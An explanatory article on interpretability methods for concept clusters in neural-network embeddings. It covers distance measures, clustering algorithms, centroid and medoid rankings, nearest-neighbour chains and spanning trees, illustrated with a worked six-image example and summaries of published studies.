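# Seeing what is inside a concept cluster: projections, similarity rankings and nearest-neighbour paths in learned embeddings

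## Embeddings, similarity and what counts as a concept cluster

An embedding is a vector, or fixed-length list of numbers, that a trained neural network assigns to an input or part of one. The word also refers to the space containing these vectors. Inputs that a model processes in similar ways tend to be near one another in that space, so photographs of bicycles, or sentences about tax, often form groups. A concept cluster is a group of nearby embeddings that people judge to share a recognisable property.

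Concept clusters matter to anyone who has to check what a network represents internally. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of the field, gives the example of a pedestrian detector. The detector's output marks people but does not label heads or legs separately, so an engineer who wants to know whether it represents body parts has to search its intermediate vectors.

### What a vector stands for

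A vision transformer, now the usual kind of network for images, cuts a picture into square patches and multiplies the pixels of each patch by a learned matrix, which gives one vector per patch. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each, an attention step mixes into every vector a weighted sum of information from the others, and a feedforward step transforms each vector on its own. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. In the version studied, a single image yields 261 vectors of 768 numbers each. Most of these belong to patches, but one, the class token, serves as a summary of the whole image.

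Language models process text in much the same way, using words or pieces of words instead of patches. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) uses the vector at a word's own position in a sentence. The same word gets a different vector in every context, so a word corresponds to a cloud of points.

The choice of vectors to cluster affects what the clusters represent. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024) clustered patch vectors and class tokens separately in four vision transformers. Halfway through the networks, the patch clusters mostly grouped shapes, textures and parts of objects. A cluster of patches from dog photographs may therefore be a cluster of ears, or of the grass under the dogs.

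Some vectors stand for no input at all. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train on the activations (the internal vectors) of the first. As Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, set it out, an encoder turns an activation x into a long list of coefficients z = ReLU(xW), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. A decoder then rebuilds x as zD, a weighted sum of rows from a learned dictionary D. Training minimises

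‖x − zD‖² + λR(z),

where R penalises codes with many non-zero coefficients. Each row of D is a direction in the embedding space, with as many numbers as x itself, so people can compare, group and plot the rows just as they do ordinary embeddings. Fel and colleagues' dictionary for DINOv2 has 32,000 rows. About eight of them are active for any one vector, and together they account for more than 88% of the variance. The "members" of a dictionary direction are the inputs that give it a large coefficient.

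### Near and far

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two vectors, √Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)². Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), and does not depend on their lengths. It ranges from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angle) to −1 (opposite directions).

The distance between the vectors a = (3, 4) and b = (6, 8) is √(9 + 16) = 5. Their cosine similarity is (18 + 32) / (5 × 10) = 1, the highest possible value, because b is a at twice the length. A third vector, c = (4, 3), is only about 1.4 from a but has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with it. The nearest neighbour of a is therefore c by distance but b by cosine similarity.

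Cosine similarity and Euclidean distance can rank neighbours differently without either being wrong. Cosine similarity ignores vector length, which loses information if length records how strongly a feature is present, but is useful if length reflects something incidental that would affect Euclidean distance. Scaling all vectors to length 1 removes the conflict, since then ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2cos(a, b) and both measures give the same order.

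Fel and colleagues found pairs of dictionary directions with a cosine near −1 that were opposite poles of a single axis, as light and dark would be. Treating directions with a low cosine as unrelated would miss this connection.

### Three ways to form groups

K-means divides samples into k groups, where the user chooses k. It starts with k centres, often placed on k of the samples. It then assigns each sample to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned samples, and repeats these two steps until the centres stop moving. This reduces the sum of squared distances from the samples to their own centres. *Clustering*, in the user guide for the widely used Python library scikit-learn, warns that this criterion assumes clusters are convex and equally wide in every direction. K-means is therefore likely to split a long or bent group. Different starting centres can also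 produce different groups, and k-means returns k groups even when the data form one continuous cloud.

Agglomerative clustering starts with each sample in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until only one is left. The result is a tree, which the user cuts at some height to get the final clusters. The linkage rule defines the distance between two clusters. Single linkage uses the shortest distance between their members, complete linkage the longest, and average linkage the mean over all pairs. Ward's method merges the pair that adds least to the squared spread within clusters, so it favours compact clusters, much as k-means does. It works only with Euclidean distance; for cosine distance, the scikit-learn documentation suggests average linkage. Single linkage can find ring-shaped or long, winding clusters, but one stray sample between two clusters is enough to make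 it merge them.

HDBSCAN, an algorithm by Campello, Moulavi and Sander, keeps the freedom of single linkage and protects it against strays. The tutorial for hdbscan, a Python library that implements it, pictures clusters as islands of high density in a sea of sparse noise. The algorithm first finds each sample's core distance, which is the distance to, say, its fifth-nearest neighbour and is large where samples are thin on the ground. It then replaces the distance between samples a and b with

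max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}.

Isolated samples end up farther from all others, while distances within dense regions stay the same. HDBSCAN then builds the shortest tree that links all samples under the new distances and removes the links one by one, longest first. When a fragment smaller than a chosen minimum size breaks off, HDBSCAN treats its samples as having dropped out of the remaining cluster. Among the larger pieces, it keeps those that persist longest as the distance threshold tightens, taking into account how many samples they retain. Samples outside every kept piece are labelled −1, for noise. A cluster can have any shape, provided it is denser than its surroundings.

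The methods differ most on data without gaps. *Clustering without clusters* (2026), a study of EEG recordings, contrasts HDBSCAN with k-means because HDBSCAN can return a single cluster or none. The study varies the minimum cluster size from 0.25% to 12% of the data and tracks the number of clusters and the share of points labelled as noise. Several real clusters should persist over much of that range, whereas a continuum should appear as one shrinking core.

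Density is hard to estimate in 768 dimensions, though. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben and colleagues first compressed their vectors to at most 50 dimensions with UMAP, a nonlinear method that keeps close neighbours close, and then ran HDBSCAN. Noise rates were still rather high. They suspect the cause was thin sampling. If so, more images from a sparse region might have turned some of the "noise" into clusters. We can therefore infer little about an image from its noise label, −1.

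### Direction, subspace, ball or curved region

Schwalbe defines a semantic concept as a notion that natural language can describe, such as "wooden", "leg" or "rainy". Researchers disagree about how embeddings represent such a notion, and the answer affects how a concept cluster's members should be laid out.

The oldest and simplest candidate for a concept is a direction in the embedding space. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) describes how to find one for a concept such as "striped". A linear classifier is trained to separate the activations for photographs of striped objects from those for random photographs, and the direction is the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Under the linear representation hypothesis, which extends this idea to the whole network, every embedding is a sum of a few directions from a very large set of nearly perpendicular ones.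 Sparse autoencoders build on this assumption.

If a concept is a direction, a list of its members ranked by their dot product with that direction is enough to display it. The list should include the middle as well as the top, because the top looks much cleaner than the concept as a whole. Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, compared the scores of patches and words that annotators had marked as showing a concept with the scores of those from samples without it. On one image dataset, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the marked patches scored above the 98th percentile of patches from images without the concept.

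Vielhaben, Bluecher and Strodthoff (2023), in *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)*, define a concept as a linear subspace, the set of all weighted sums of several basis vectors, instead of a single direction. They cluster feature vectors and then use principal component analysis (PCA) to describe each cluster by its main axes of variation. A member's score is the length of the part of its vector that lies within the subspace. Two images can have equal scores even when their vectors point in quite different directions within the subspace, so a single ranked list would place them together. Plotting members on a plane, or ranking them separately along each axis, suits this definition better.

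K-means implicitly defines a cluster as a ball around a centre. Schwalbe describes a method called ACE that clusters the vectors of image segments this way, treats each cluster as a concept and uses its centre as the concept vector. Only distance from the centre matters here, so the natural display orders the cluster's members from nearest the centre to farthest.

In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) model the activations of two language models as thousands of Gaussian regions. Each region is a stretched version of the ball, with a centre and a few directions of local variation. The regions range from narrow, such as one around the word "National" in varying contexts, to broad, such as one covering films of many genres. A large theme such as emotions spans several neighbouring regions, so even a faithful display of one region would show only part of the concept.

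The broadest definition of a concept cluster allows a curved region of any shape. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) starts from the values a concept can take. If the values form an interval, their embeddings trace a curve, and if the values form a circle, their embeddings trace a loop. Bhalla and colleagues found such shapes in Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, where the days of the week lie on a ring and colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface.

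When the members of a cluster form a ring, as the seven days of the week do, ranking them by distance from the centre is almost useless. The centre is the average of the days and is about equally far from all of them, so which day ranks first is accidental. Moving from each day to its nearest neighbour would recover the order of the week. Ranking members along a straight axis can also mislead, though more subtly. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the example of a helix, (t, cos t, sin t). The first coordinate is exactly t, so ranking along that axis puts every member in the right order but doesn't show the coil.

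Bhalla and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders often cover a curved concept with many dictionary directions, each active on only a stretch of it. For days of the week, the top members of one direction may be Tuesdays and Wednesdays, while other directions cover the remaining days.

In *MAxBench*, Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) compared several of these shapes. They fitted each shape to a language model's activations for a concept such as animals or countries, drew random points from it, and pushed the model's activations towards those points. A second model then rated the resulting text, partly on whether it mentioned the concept and how wide a range of instances it included. On a scale from 0 to 2, single directions scored 0.68 and 1.04 in the smallest model, Gemma-3-1B. Subspaces that pass through the concept's average, and need not contain the origin, scored between 1.54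 and 1.59. Points scattered evenly in all directions around that average scored 1.39.

That last figure supports the ball, but only in Gemma-3-1B; the same baseline did much worse in the three other models. The evidence for curves is also mixed. For the days of the week, a closed curve beat every flat shape in Gemma-3-27B (1.93 against 1.84 at best), roughly tied in Qwen-3.5-4B, and lost in Llama-3.1-8B (1.71 against 1.81). The test measures how well a shape steers a model's output, which is only indirect evidence of how a concept's members are arranged. Still, the results give little reason to assume one shape for all concepts, or to trust a display that does.

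### Cluster, concept and class label

Suppose k-means returns a group of 200 photographs from a large collection, and every one of them shows a dog in snow.

The cluster is geometric and depends on the model, the distance measure, the algorithm and its settings. A larger k might split the group into sled teams and close-ups, and a smaller k might merge it with the wolves. The model matters as much as the settings. When Shafran and colleagues divided activations into 32,000 regions, most regions in Gemma-2-2B were narrow and tied to particular words, while those in Llama-3.1-8B remained mostly broad and thematic.

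A class label comes from outside the embedding. Someone attached "husky" or "malamute" to each photograph, perhaps for another purpose. Labels need not match either clusters or concepts. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, imagine a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. The classifier has to place the four classes so that flat boundaries can separate them, but it doesn't have to put the striped animals on one side of a single boundary and the plain ones on the other. "Striped" may well occupy two separate clusters, and someone who inspects only the one containing tigers will call the concept "tiger".

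A concept is an interpretation of a cluster, and the same cluster can support several. "Dog", "snow", "dog in snow", "furry animal outdoors" and "dark shape on a white ground" all fit the 200 photographs of dogs in snow. More photographs from inside the cluster won't show which interpretation is best. Photographs of an empty ski slope and a dog on a sofa would help. If the slope lands in the cluster and the sofa dog lands far away, "snow" becomes the better interpretation. If the collection has no photographs of snow without dogs, the question can't be answered from these data. Vielhaben and colleagues name this as a limitation in *Beyond Scalars*. A cluster may represent a colour but look like a dog cluster because the only patches of that colour in the dataset come from dogs.

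### Why someone has to look

A clustering algorithm returns numbered lists of vectors, without names. Automatic naming helps, but a name can fit most members of a cluster and still miss what they share. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) attaches words to the directions of a sparse autoencoder, and the direction it names "rainbow" also responds to very colourful birds and to bell peppers in several colours. A better name might be "many bright colours at once", but we need to look at the images to see that.

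One weakness of inspecting clusters by eye is that people nearly always find a pattern. Shafran and colleagues had a language model label each of their regions from 25 text samples, and compared its labels with those of graduate students. The model and the students could answer "no pattern" but rarely did. The regions may be that coherent, or 25 samples chosen because they fit a region well may suggest a theme to almost anyone. What people find depends largely on which members they see and how those members are arranged. Three arrangements are common.

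A similarity ranking lists the members from most to least similar to the cluster's central point, which may be the centroid (the average vector) or the medoid (the most central real member). A nearest-neighbour chain starts at one member and repeatedly moves to the closest unvisited member. A projection places every member on a plane, using either a linear method such as PCA or a nonlinear one such as t-SNE or UMAP.

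## Ranking members by similarity to a central point

Many studies that rank a cluster's members by similarity examine only the first five or ten, so the choice of central point largely determines which members people see.

### Centroid, medoid and exemplars

The centroid of n vectors x₁, …, xₙ is their average,

c = (1/n) Σᵢ xᵢ.

The centroid is the point with the smallest total squared Euclidean distance to the members. It is quick to compute, and k-means already produces it. But it may not coincide with any sample, and there may be no samples near it, as with the ring formed by the days of the week. One very distant member can also pull it away from all the others.

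The medoid is the member with the smallest total distance to the rest,

m = argmin over xⱼ of Σᵢ d(xᵢ, xⱼ),

where d can be any measure of distance. Because the medoid is a real sample, people can look at it. It also works for data that have no sensible average. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Memes in LLMs*, group test questions by which language models answer them correctly. Each question is a string of ones and zeros, and averaging such strings gives fractions that no question could have. As the prototype of each group they take the question with the largest total similarity to the others, which is a medoid.

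A medoid takes longer to find because the search requires the distance between every pair of members (about 288 million pairs for 24,000 samples). The more serious drawback is that one sample represents the whole cluster. If the cluster has two halves, the medoid comes from one of them, and a tiny difference in total distance may determine which.

HDBSCAN can supply several exemplars instead of one centre. Let λₓ be 1 divided by the distance threshold at which sample x drops out of the cluster; samples in dense spots drop out late and have a high λ. The documentation for hdbscan follows the cluster down to its leaves, the pieces that don't split any further, and takes the samples with the highest λ in each leaf L:

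exemplars(C) = ⋃ over leaves L of {x ∈ L : λₓ = max λ in L}.

A long or bent cluster thus gets exemplars from several of its parts, whereas choosing the points with the highest λ overall would represent only the densest part. In *Beyond Scalars*, Vielhaben and colleagues measure how close a vector is to a concept partly by its distance to such points. They argue that distance from a centroid gives distorted scores unless the cluster is a ball. But exemplars depend on density estimates. If the user sets the minimum cluster size too high, real subgroups never become separate leaves, and all the exemplars may come from the same part of the cluster.

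Cosine similarity to the centroid is undefined if the centroid is zero, because the formula divides by the centroid's length. Centring the cluster, which means subtracting its average from each of its vectors, makes the centroid zero. In practice, rounding often leaves a tiny non-zero centroid, so the software still returns a ranking, but rounding errors determine the order. Centring the whole dataset usually doesn't cause this problem, because the cluster's average still differs from the dataset's average.

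### Six photographs of dogs

Six invented photographs illustrate these differences. Three show dogs on snow, three show dogs on grass, and each has an embedding of only three numbers.

| Image | Ground | Vector | Distance from centroid | Distance from D | Cosine with D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | grass | (1, 0, −1) | 1.41 | 0 | 1 |
| A | snow | (−2, 0, 1) | 2.24 | 3.61 | −0.95 |
| E | grass | (3, −1, 0) | 3.16 | 2.45 | 0.67 |
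| B | snow | (−3, 2, 0) | 3.61 | 4.58 | −0.59 |
| C | snow | (−5, −1, 0) | 5.10 | 6.16 | −0.69 |
| F | grass | (6, 0, 0) | 6.00 | 5.10 | 0.71 |

The six vectors add up to zero, so the centroid is the origin, (0, 0, 0). The distance from A to the centroid, for example, is √((−2)² + 0² + 1²) = √5 ≈ 2.24. The medoid is D, whose distances to the other five images add up to 21.9. A has the next smallest total, 22.6.

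The first coordinate alone separates the images into two groups, since it is negative for every snow image and positive for every grass image. Ranking the images by Euclidean distance from the centroid mixes these groups, giving the order D, A, E, B, C, F (grass, snow, grass, snow, snow, grass). A reader of this list would reasonably call the cluster "dogs" and have no reason to suspect two groups.

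The split doesn't show because distance from the centre contains no information about direction. Two members at distances r and s from the centre can be as little as |r − s| or as much as r + s apart. C and F are next to each other at the end of the list, but they are 11.0 apart, farther than any other pair. (A nearest-neighbour chain measures distances between members, so it doesn't have this particular problem.)

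Starting from the medoid, D, changes the order to D, E, A, B, F, C, which still mixes grass and snow images. Cosine similarity with D separates them better here, since it is positive for the other two grass images and negative for all the snow images. This works because the origin happens to lie between the two groups.

The example also shows the effect of an outlier. If F moves from (6, 0, 0) to (60, 0, 0), the centroid shifts to (9, 0, 0), more than 6 units from the nearest image, but the medoid is still D.

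HDBSCAN's exemplars reveal the split, but only narrowly. With a minimum cluster size of two and each core distance set to the distance to the nearest neighbour, the algorithm first cuts the link between A and D, at 3.61, which separates snow from grass. C then drops out of the snow group at 3.32 and F out of the grass group at 3.16, while the other four stay until 2.45. The exemplars are therefore A and B on snow, and D and E on grass. But the A–D link is only 9% longer than the A–C link, so a small change in one photograph could have produced different leaf clusters.

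### Typical and atypical members

The idea of ranking members by typicality comes from psychology. In the 1970s Eleanor Rosch argued from experiments that people treat category membership as a matter of degree, so that a pigeon is a better example of a bird than a penguin. Vidal Pino, Nascimento and Campos (2021), in *Introducing the structural bases of typicality effects in deep learning*, looked for similar degrees of typicality in image classifiers.

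Their central point is a centroid with two changes. It averages only the typical members of a category, and the distance from it gives some features more weight than others:

δ(o) = Σⱼ |ωⱼ| · |fⱼ − μⱼ|.

Here fⱼ is the j-th feature of image o, μⱼ is the average of that feature over the typical members, and ωⱼ is the classifier's weight for that feature in this category. Features that are irrelevant to the category have little effect on the measure. The same researchers had introduced the measure in *Global Semantic Description of Objects based on Prototype Theory* (2019), where they stress that the vector of averages describes an ideal member, not a real one.

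They took categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and features from VGG16, an older image classifier. For each category they displayed the five images closest to the prototype and the five farthest from it. The closest images showed the category's distinctive features clearly. The farthest had fewer of them or were hard to make out, although they still belonged to the category. The researchers also tested the classifier's score for the category as a measure of typicality. Images with the same score could look very different, whereas images at the same distance from the prototype looked about equally representative.

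The researchers had no human ratings of typicality, so they judged these comparisons by eye. For the same reason, they treated images as "typical" if VGG16 assigned them to the category with a probability of at least 98%, and averaged these to get the prototype. Distance from the prototype may therefore mainly measure how easily VGG16 classifies an image, which would explain why unclear pictures come last.

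Showing both ends of the ranking is still more informative than showing only the top, because the far end gives some idea of how different an image can be and still belong to the cluster. But it may not reveal subgroups. Among the six dogs, the two closest images show one dog on grass and one on snow, and so do the two farthest.

### Naming a cluster from its five nearest members

A study of a robot-control model shows how much a cluster's few most central members can leave out. The model, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5, turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Wulff, Lanza and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models*, recorded 24,000 embeddings, 1,000 from each of 24 tabletop tasks, at several layers of the model. They clustered each layer separately and named the ten largest clusters from the five members nearest each centroid, each a short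 video with its instruction. A vision-language model, LLaVA 72B, described each video in a sentence and then condensed the five sentences into one label.

The labels were nearly identical. One was "The robot's hand picks up an object and places it into a container", and another differed mainly in adding that the object came from a surface. Wulff and colleagues scored the labels with CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, by comparing each label with frames from the cluster's videos. Mean scores were between 0.21 and 0.23 for every layer and every variant of the clustering. The researchers warn that the videos are short and all look much alike, which probably limits the scores however good the clusters are. The test also doesn't penalize vague labels, so a label about putting objects into containers would probably score about as well on another cluster.

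When the researchers compared the distributions of whole clusters, they found that the clusters differed in how far into a task their samples came from and in the positions of the robot's joints. The differences in timing were clearer in a late layer of the part that generates movements than in the part that processes images and language. For the arm joints, the average distance between clusters was about 20% greater in that late layer. Neither timing nor joint position appears in the example labels. Five videos are too few to show that a cluster's members come mostly from, say, the end of a task, and a sentence summarising each whole video is unlikely to mention it.

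### The top of the list or the whole range

There is still a good argument for looking at the top of the ranking. Goldberg and colleagues asked which activation scores give the most reliable evidence that a concept is present. They declared a concept present in an image or text if at least one patch or word scored above a threshold, and varied the threshold. For most concepts, detection was best when the threshold let through only the top 5–10% of scores from patches or words marked with the concept. Lower thresholds admitted more real instances, but also too many false ones.

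On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the method reached an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.69 for the next best method, which was to ask the model directly whether the concept was present. The F1 score penalizes both missed and false detections.

Goldberg and colleagues trace this pattern to attention. They prove that gaps between scores grow from layer to layer in a simplified attention step that reads and writes along a concept's direction. As long as a few scores are much higher than the rest, the gaps among the high scores grow fastest. A few patches separate from the background while most remain mixed with it. They found the same pattern when the concept vector was the average of labelled examples or a k-means centre. The cut-off made little difference for sparse autoencoder directions, perhaps because the training already suppresses weak coefficients.

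Detecting a concept, however, is a different task from describing what a direction or cluster contains. One of the study's photographs shows a dog reflected in a car mirror. The region with the dog scores fairly high for "person" as well as for "animal", though nobody is in the picture. Its "person" scores are below the extreme range, so it would not appear among the top examples. Someone who looked only at those examples would conclude that the direction responds to people and would not see that it also responds to this dog.

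Sampling the whole range, for instance five members from each tenth of the ranking, reveals such cases and shows where the apparent theme starts to fade. The top-ranked members can share a clear theme even when the response is very broad. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026), for example, a neuron labelled "field" responded to 94% of new images of fields but also to 75% of other images.

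However, samples from the middle are hard to interpret. They may have little in common except their distance from the centre, and a viewer can't tell whether a strange image is an error or belongs to a subgroup. A compromise is to contrast the two extremes. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes an experimental design by Borowski and colleagues in which people see the images that activate a neuron most and least, then pick which of two new images also activates it strongly. The contrast makes it easier to see what changes along the ranking, but it doesn't show the middle.

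The top-ranked members of a concept cluster are a sensible basis for a hypothesis about what the cluster contains. The hypothesis may not hold for the remaining members, so an analyst needs to examine both.

### Different collections, different top members

The top of a ranking also depends on which samples were available. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues demonstrated this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), using BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They computed a 768-number embedding for each of 624,712 sentences from four collections, then treated each coordinate as a "neuron" and read the ten sentences with the highest value on it.

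Among questions from Quora, the top sentences for neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they began with dates and described historical events. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and bags. Each list on its own suggested a clear concept.

To find out how common this was, two annotators judged whether each set of ten sentences had a pattern, without knowing whether the set was random or came from the top of a ranking. Both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ranked sets for neurons but in only 14% of the random sets, so they were not purely imagining the patterns. But both also found one in 82% of the top-ranked sets for randomly chosen directions in the embedding space. A coherent top ten is therefore no evidence that the model uses that particular direction to represent a concept.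 On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by the shape of the data. Each collection occupies its own region of the embedding space, and neighbouring sentences resemble one another. The sentences farthest in a given direction often come from one small neighbourhood, so they share a theme whatever the direction means. In another collection, the sentences farthest in the same direction come from a different neighbourhood with another theme.

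To test whether local resemblance contributes to the illusion, they checked whether top sentences were as close to each other as to their nearest neighbours in the full space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two sets of distances averaged 0.026 for directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant overall, but both values are small, and in two of the four collections the difference could be due to chance. So local resemblance probably contributes, but this measure doesn't show that it accounts for most of the illusion.

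Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places. A single question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was among the top sentences for 56 neurons. Removing the most distant 1%, or even 10%, did not eliminate the illusion.

The researchers did find some directions with a stable meaning by using the whole range of activations. They divided each neuron's activations into five bands and counted how often particular words occurred in each. Within a single collection, the frequency rose or fell steadily through all five bands for 23–30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. For 1.9% of pairs this held in all four collections, far more often than chance would produce. The words that changed steadily for the most neurons were ordinary ones such as "can", "is" and "was". These are much less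 striking than song meanings or historical events, and a reader of top-ten lists would hardly have noticed them.

BERT is an old and small model, and the main experiments covered only its last layer, but the criticised practice is still current. Researchers interpret the units of sparse autoencoders through the examples that activate them most strongly, as *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) calls for checking directly whether different datasets pick out the same neurons, because a classifier trained on one dataset may work on another even if they do not. The equivalent check for a concept cluster is to rank samples from a second collection by their similarity to the same central point. If the theme changes, the original theme depended on the first collection at least as much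 as on the model.

### When small gaps in similarity mean little

A ranking places a member with a similarity of 0.912 above one with 0.911 even if the difference means nothing. Such small gaps are common in spaces with hundreds of dimensions.

The squared distance from a centroid is a sum with one term for each coordinate. If the d coordinates are independent and normally distributed around the centroid with a variance of 1, the sum has an average of d and a standard deviation of √(2d), which is √(2/d) of the average. That ratio is 82% in three dimensions but only 5% in 768. In 768 dimensions, the distance averages about 27.7, with a standard deviation of 0.7. Among 1,000 such members, the nearest would be about 25.4 from the centroid and the farthest about 30. No member is near the centroid, and the one ranked most "typical" is only about 15% closer to it than the one ranked last.

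Real embeddings are less extreme, because their coordinates are correlated and the data vary mostly along fewer directions, but the effect can still matter. When Wulff and colleagues clustered their 24,000 robot embeddings at full length, they obtained an average of about 15,700 clusters, most with very few members. After they used PCA to compress the embeddings to 100 numbers, the average fell to 26. They blame the high dimensionality and cite a 1999 paper by Beyer and colleagues, *When Is "Nearest Neighbor" Meaningful?* They also used different distance thresholds for the compressed data, so dimensionality may not explain the whole drop.

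A few large coordinates can also make all similarities nearly equal. Adding 20 to the first coordinate of each of the six dog vectors leaves the distances between images unchanged, but the cosines with D now run from 0.992 to 0.999. The gap between the lowest-ranked grass image and the highest-ranked snow image shrinks from 1.26 to about 0.001. In this example the gap still separates the groups correctly, and subtracting the average would restore the original cosines. Judging the size of a gap therefore requires knowing how the coordinates are distributed.

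A more fundamental objection is that cosine values can depend on arbitrary features of training. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, examine recommender systems that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of two vectors. For a user (3, 4) and two items, (1, 2) and (2, −1), the predictions are 11 and 2, and the cosine between the items is 0. Multiplying the first coordinate of every item by 10 and dividing the first coordinate of every user by 10 changes the user to (0.3, 4) and the items to (10, 2) and (20, −1). The predictions are still 11 and 2, but the cosine between the items is now 0.97. Rescaling the second coordinate instead gives −0.97.

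Whether training rules this out depends on the objective. One common objective is to minimise

‖X − XABᵀ‖² + λ‖ABᵀ‖²,

where X records which users chose which items, and A and B contain the learned vectors. Only the product ABᵀ appears, so replacing A with AD and B with BD⁻¹, for any invertible diagonal matrix D, changes nothing. Steck and colleagues show that in an extreme case one permitted rescaling gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and moderate rescalings produced very different patterns of similarity. A second objective, which penalises the two sets of vectors separately, has only one solution apart from rotations, and rotations leave cosines unchanged. Even then, as they point out, nobody knows whether the resulting cosines are the best measure of similarity in meaning.

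Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the mathematics but blames the training. If training requires every item vector to have length 1, rescaling the vectors would generally break that rule, so the arbitrary choice disappears. Normalising the vectors after training doesn't help, because the rescaling has already changed the angles. Steck and colleagues also list training directly on cosine similarity as one remedy. Bouhsine notes that CLIP and many sentence-embedding models already normalise during training.

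This reply works for the final embeddings of such models, but concept clusters often come from intermediate layers, where the constraint doesn't apply. Bouhsine concedes that in deep networks several ordinary training techniques each favour some scaling of the coordinates at each layer, and that their combined effect is hard to trace. Steck and colleagues expect the same difficulty, although their proofs cover only linear models.

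An analyst can test whether a ranking depends on the choice of distance measure and scaling by repeating it with Euclidean distance, with cosine similarity, and after scaling each coordinate to the same variance. Some rankings barely change. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that normalising BERT's vectors left the top-ranked sentences largely the same, because most of the vectors already had a length of about 14.

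## Walking through a cluster from neighbour to neighbour

The phrase "nearest-neighbour path" has two meanings. In one, an analyst picks a sample and lists the others by their similarity to it. Many of the engineers and researchers interviewed for *Embedding Projector* (2016), a paper on a tool for exploring embeddings, wanted to inspect neighbours this way. The result is a similarity ranking with a chosen sample as its centre. In the other meaning, each sample leads to the next, so the point of comparison moves along the path. (The "cluster paths" of Kroeger and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Cluster Paths*, are different again: they record which cluster an input falls into at each layer of a network.)

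### The greedy chain

The simplest moving path is the greedy chain. It starts at some sample x₁ and repeatedly goes to the closest unvisited one,

xₜ₊₁ = argmin over unvisited x of d(xₜ, x),

until none are left. The rule is "greedy" because it takes the shortest next step without regard to later ones.

The six dog photographs give different chains from different starting points:

| Start | Order | Longest step | Total length |
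|---|---|---|---|
| D | D, E, F, A, B, C | 8.06 | 19.73 |
| F | F, E, D, A, B, C | 3.61 | 15.27 |
| E | E, D, A, B, C, F | 11.05 | 23.16 |

Starting from the medoid, D, the steps are 2.45, 3.16, 8.06, 2.45 and 3.61. The chain shows all the grass images and then all the snow images, which neither ranking by distance did. The long third step marks the change of group but exaggerates the gap. The snow image A is only 3.61 from D, but the chain leaves the grass group from F, at its far edge. So a long step doesn't measure the distance between two groups.

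The chain from F happens to be the shortest possible path through all six images, but the chain from E leaves the grass group too early. After D, the closest unvisited image is A, on snow, so the chain moves there and returns for F only at the end. A viewer might take F for an outlier or an error. Neither F nor C is the nearest neighbour of any other image, and in this chain they come last. Longer greedy chains also tend to skip such samples early on and collect them at the end in a series of long jumps. Printing the length of each step next to the images helps, as does trying several starting points.

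### Spanning trees

A minimum spanning tree links all the samples without loops, using the smallest possible total length, and does not require choosing a starting point. Kruskal's algorithm builds it by going through the pairs of samples from closest to farthest and linking each pair unless the two are already connected.

For the dogs, the algorithm adds D–E and A–B (2.45 each), E–F (3.16), A–C (3.32) and finally A–D (3.61). It skips B–C, which is also 3.61, because A already connects those two. The tree therefore joins the groups at their closest points, A and D, and the length of that link is the gap between the groups.

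*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) proves that a minimum spanning tree links every sample to its nearest neighbour, and that these links make up at least half of the tree. Here they make up four of the five links, and only A–D would be missing from a list of nearest neighbours.

*Global Optimal Path-Based Clustering Algorithm* (Liu and Zhang, 2019) explains that no path between two samples has a smaller longest step than the path in the tree. The tree path from F to C is F, E, D, A, C, and none of its steps is longer than 3.61. Tree paths are therefore a good choice for showing how one kind of image gradually changes into another.

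Cutting the longest link of the tree is an old way to find clusters, and HDBSCAN refines it. Liu and Zhang warn that outliers make the simple version unreliable. If F moves to (60, 0, 0), the longest link becomes E–F, and cutting it isolates F while leaving the other five photographs together. A tree is also harder to read than a chain because it branches. At A, one branch leads to B and another to C, and neither comes first.

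### Shortest routes through a neighbour graph

A neighbour graph links each sample to its k nearest neighbours. Two samples are usually linked if either is among the other's k nearest. The length of a route through the graph is the sum of the lengths of its links, and a standard algorithm such as Dijkstra's finds the shortest route between two samples.

With k = 2, the shortest route from F to C is F, D, A, C, with a length of 12.02. The tree's path through E has smaller steps but is longer, at 12.53. With k = 1, the graph splits into the grass images and the snow images, so no route connects F to C.

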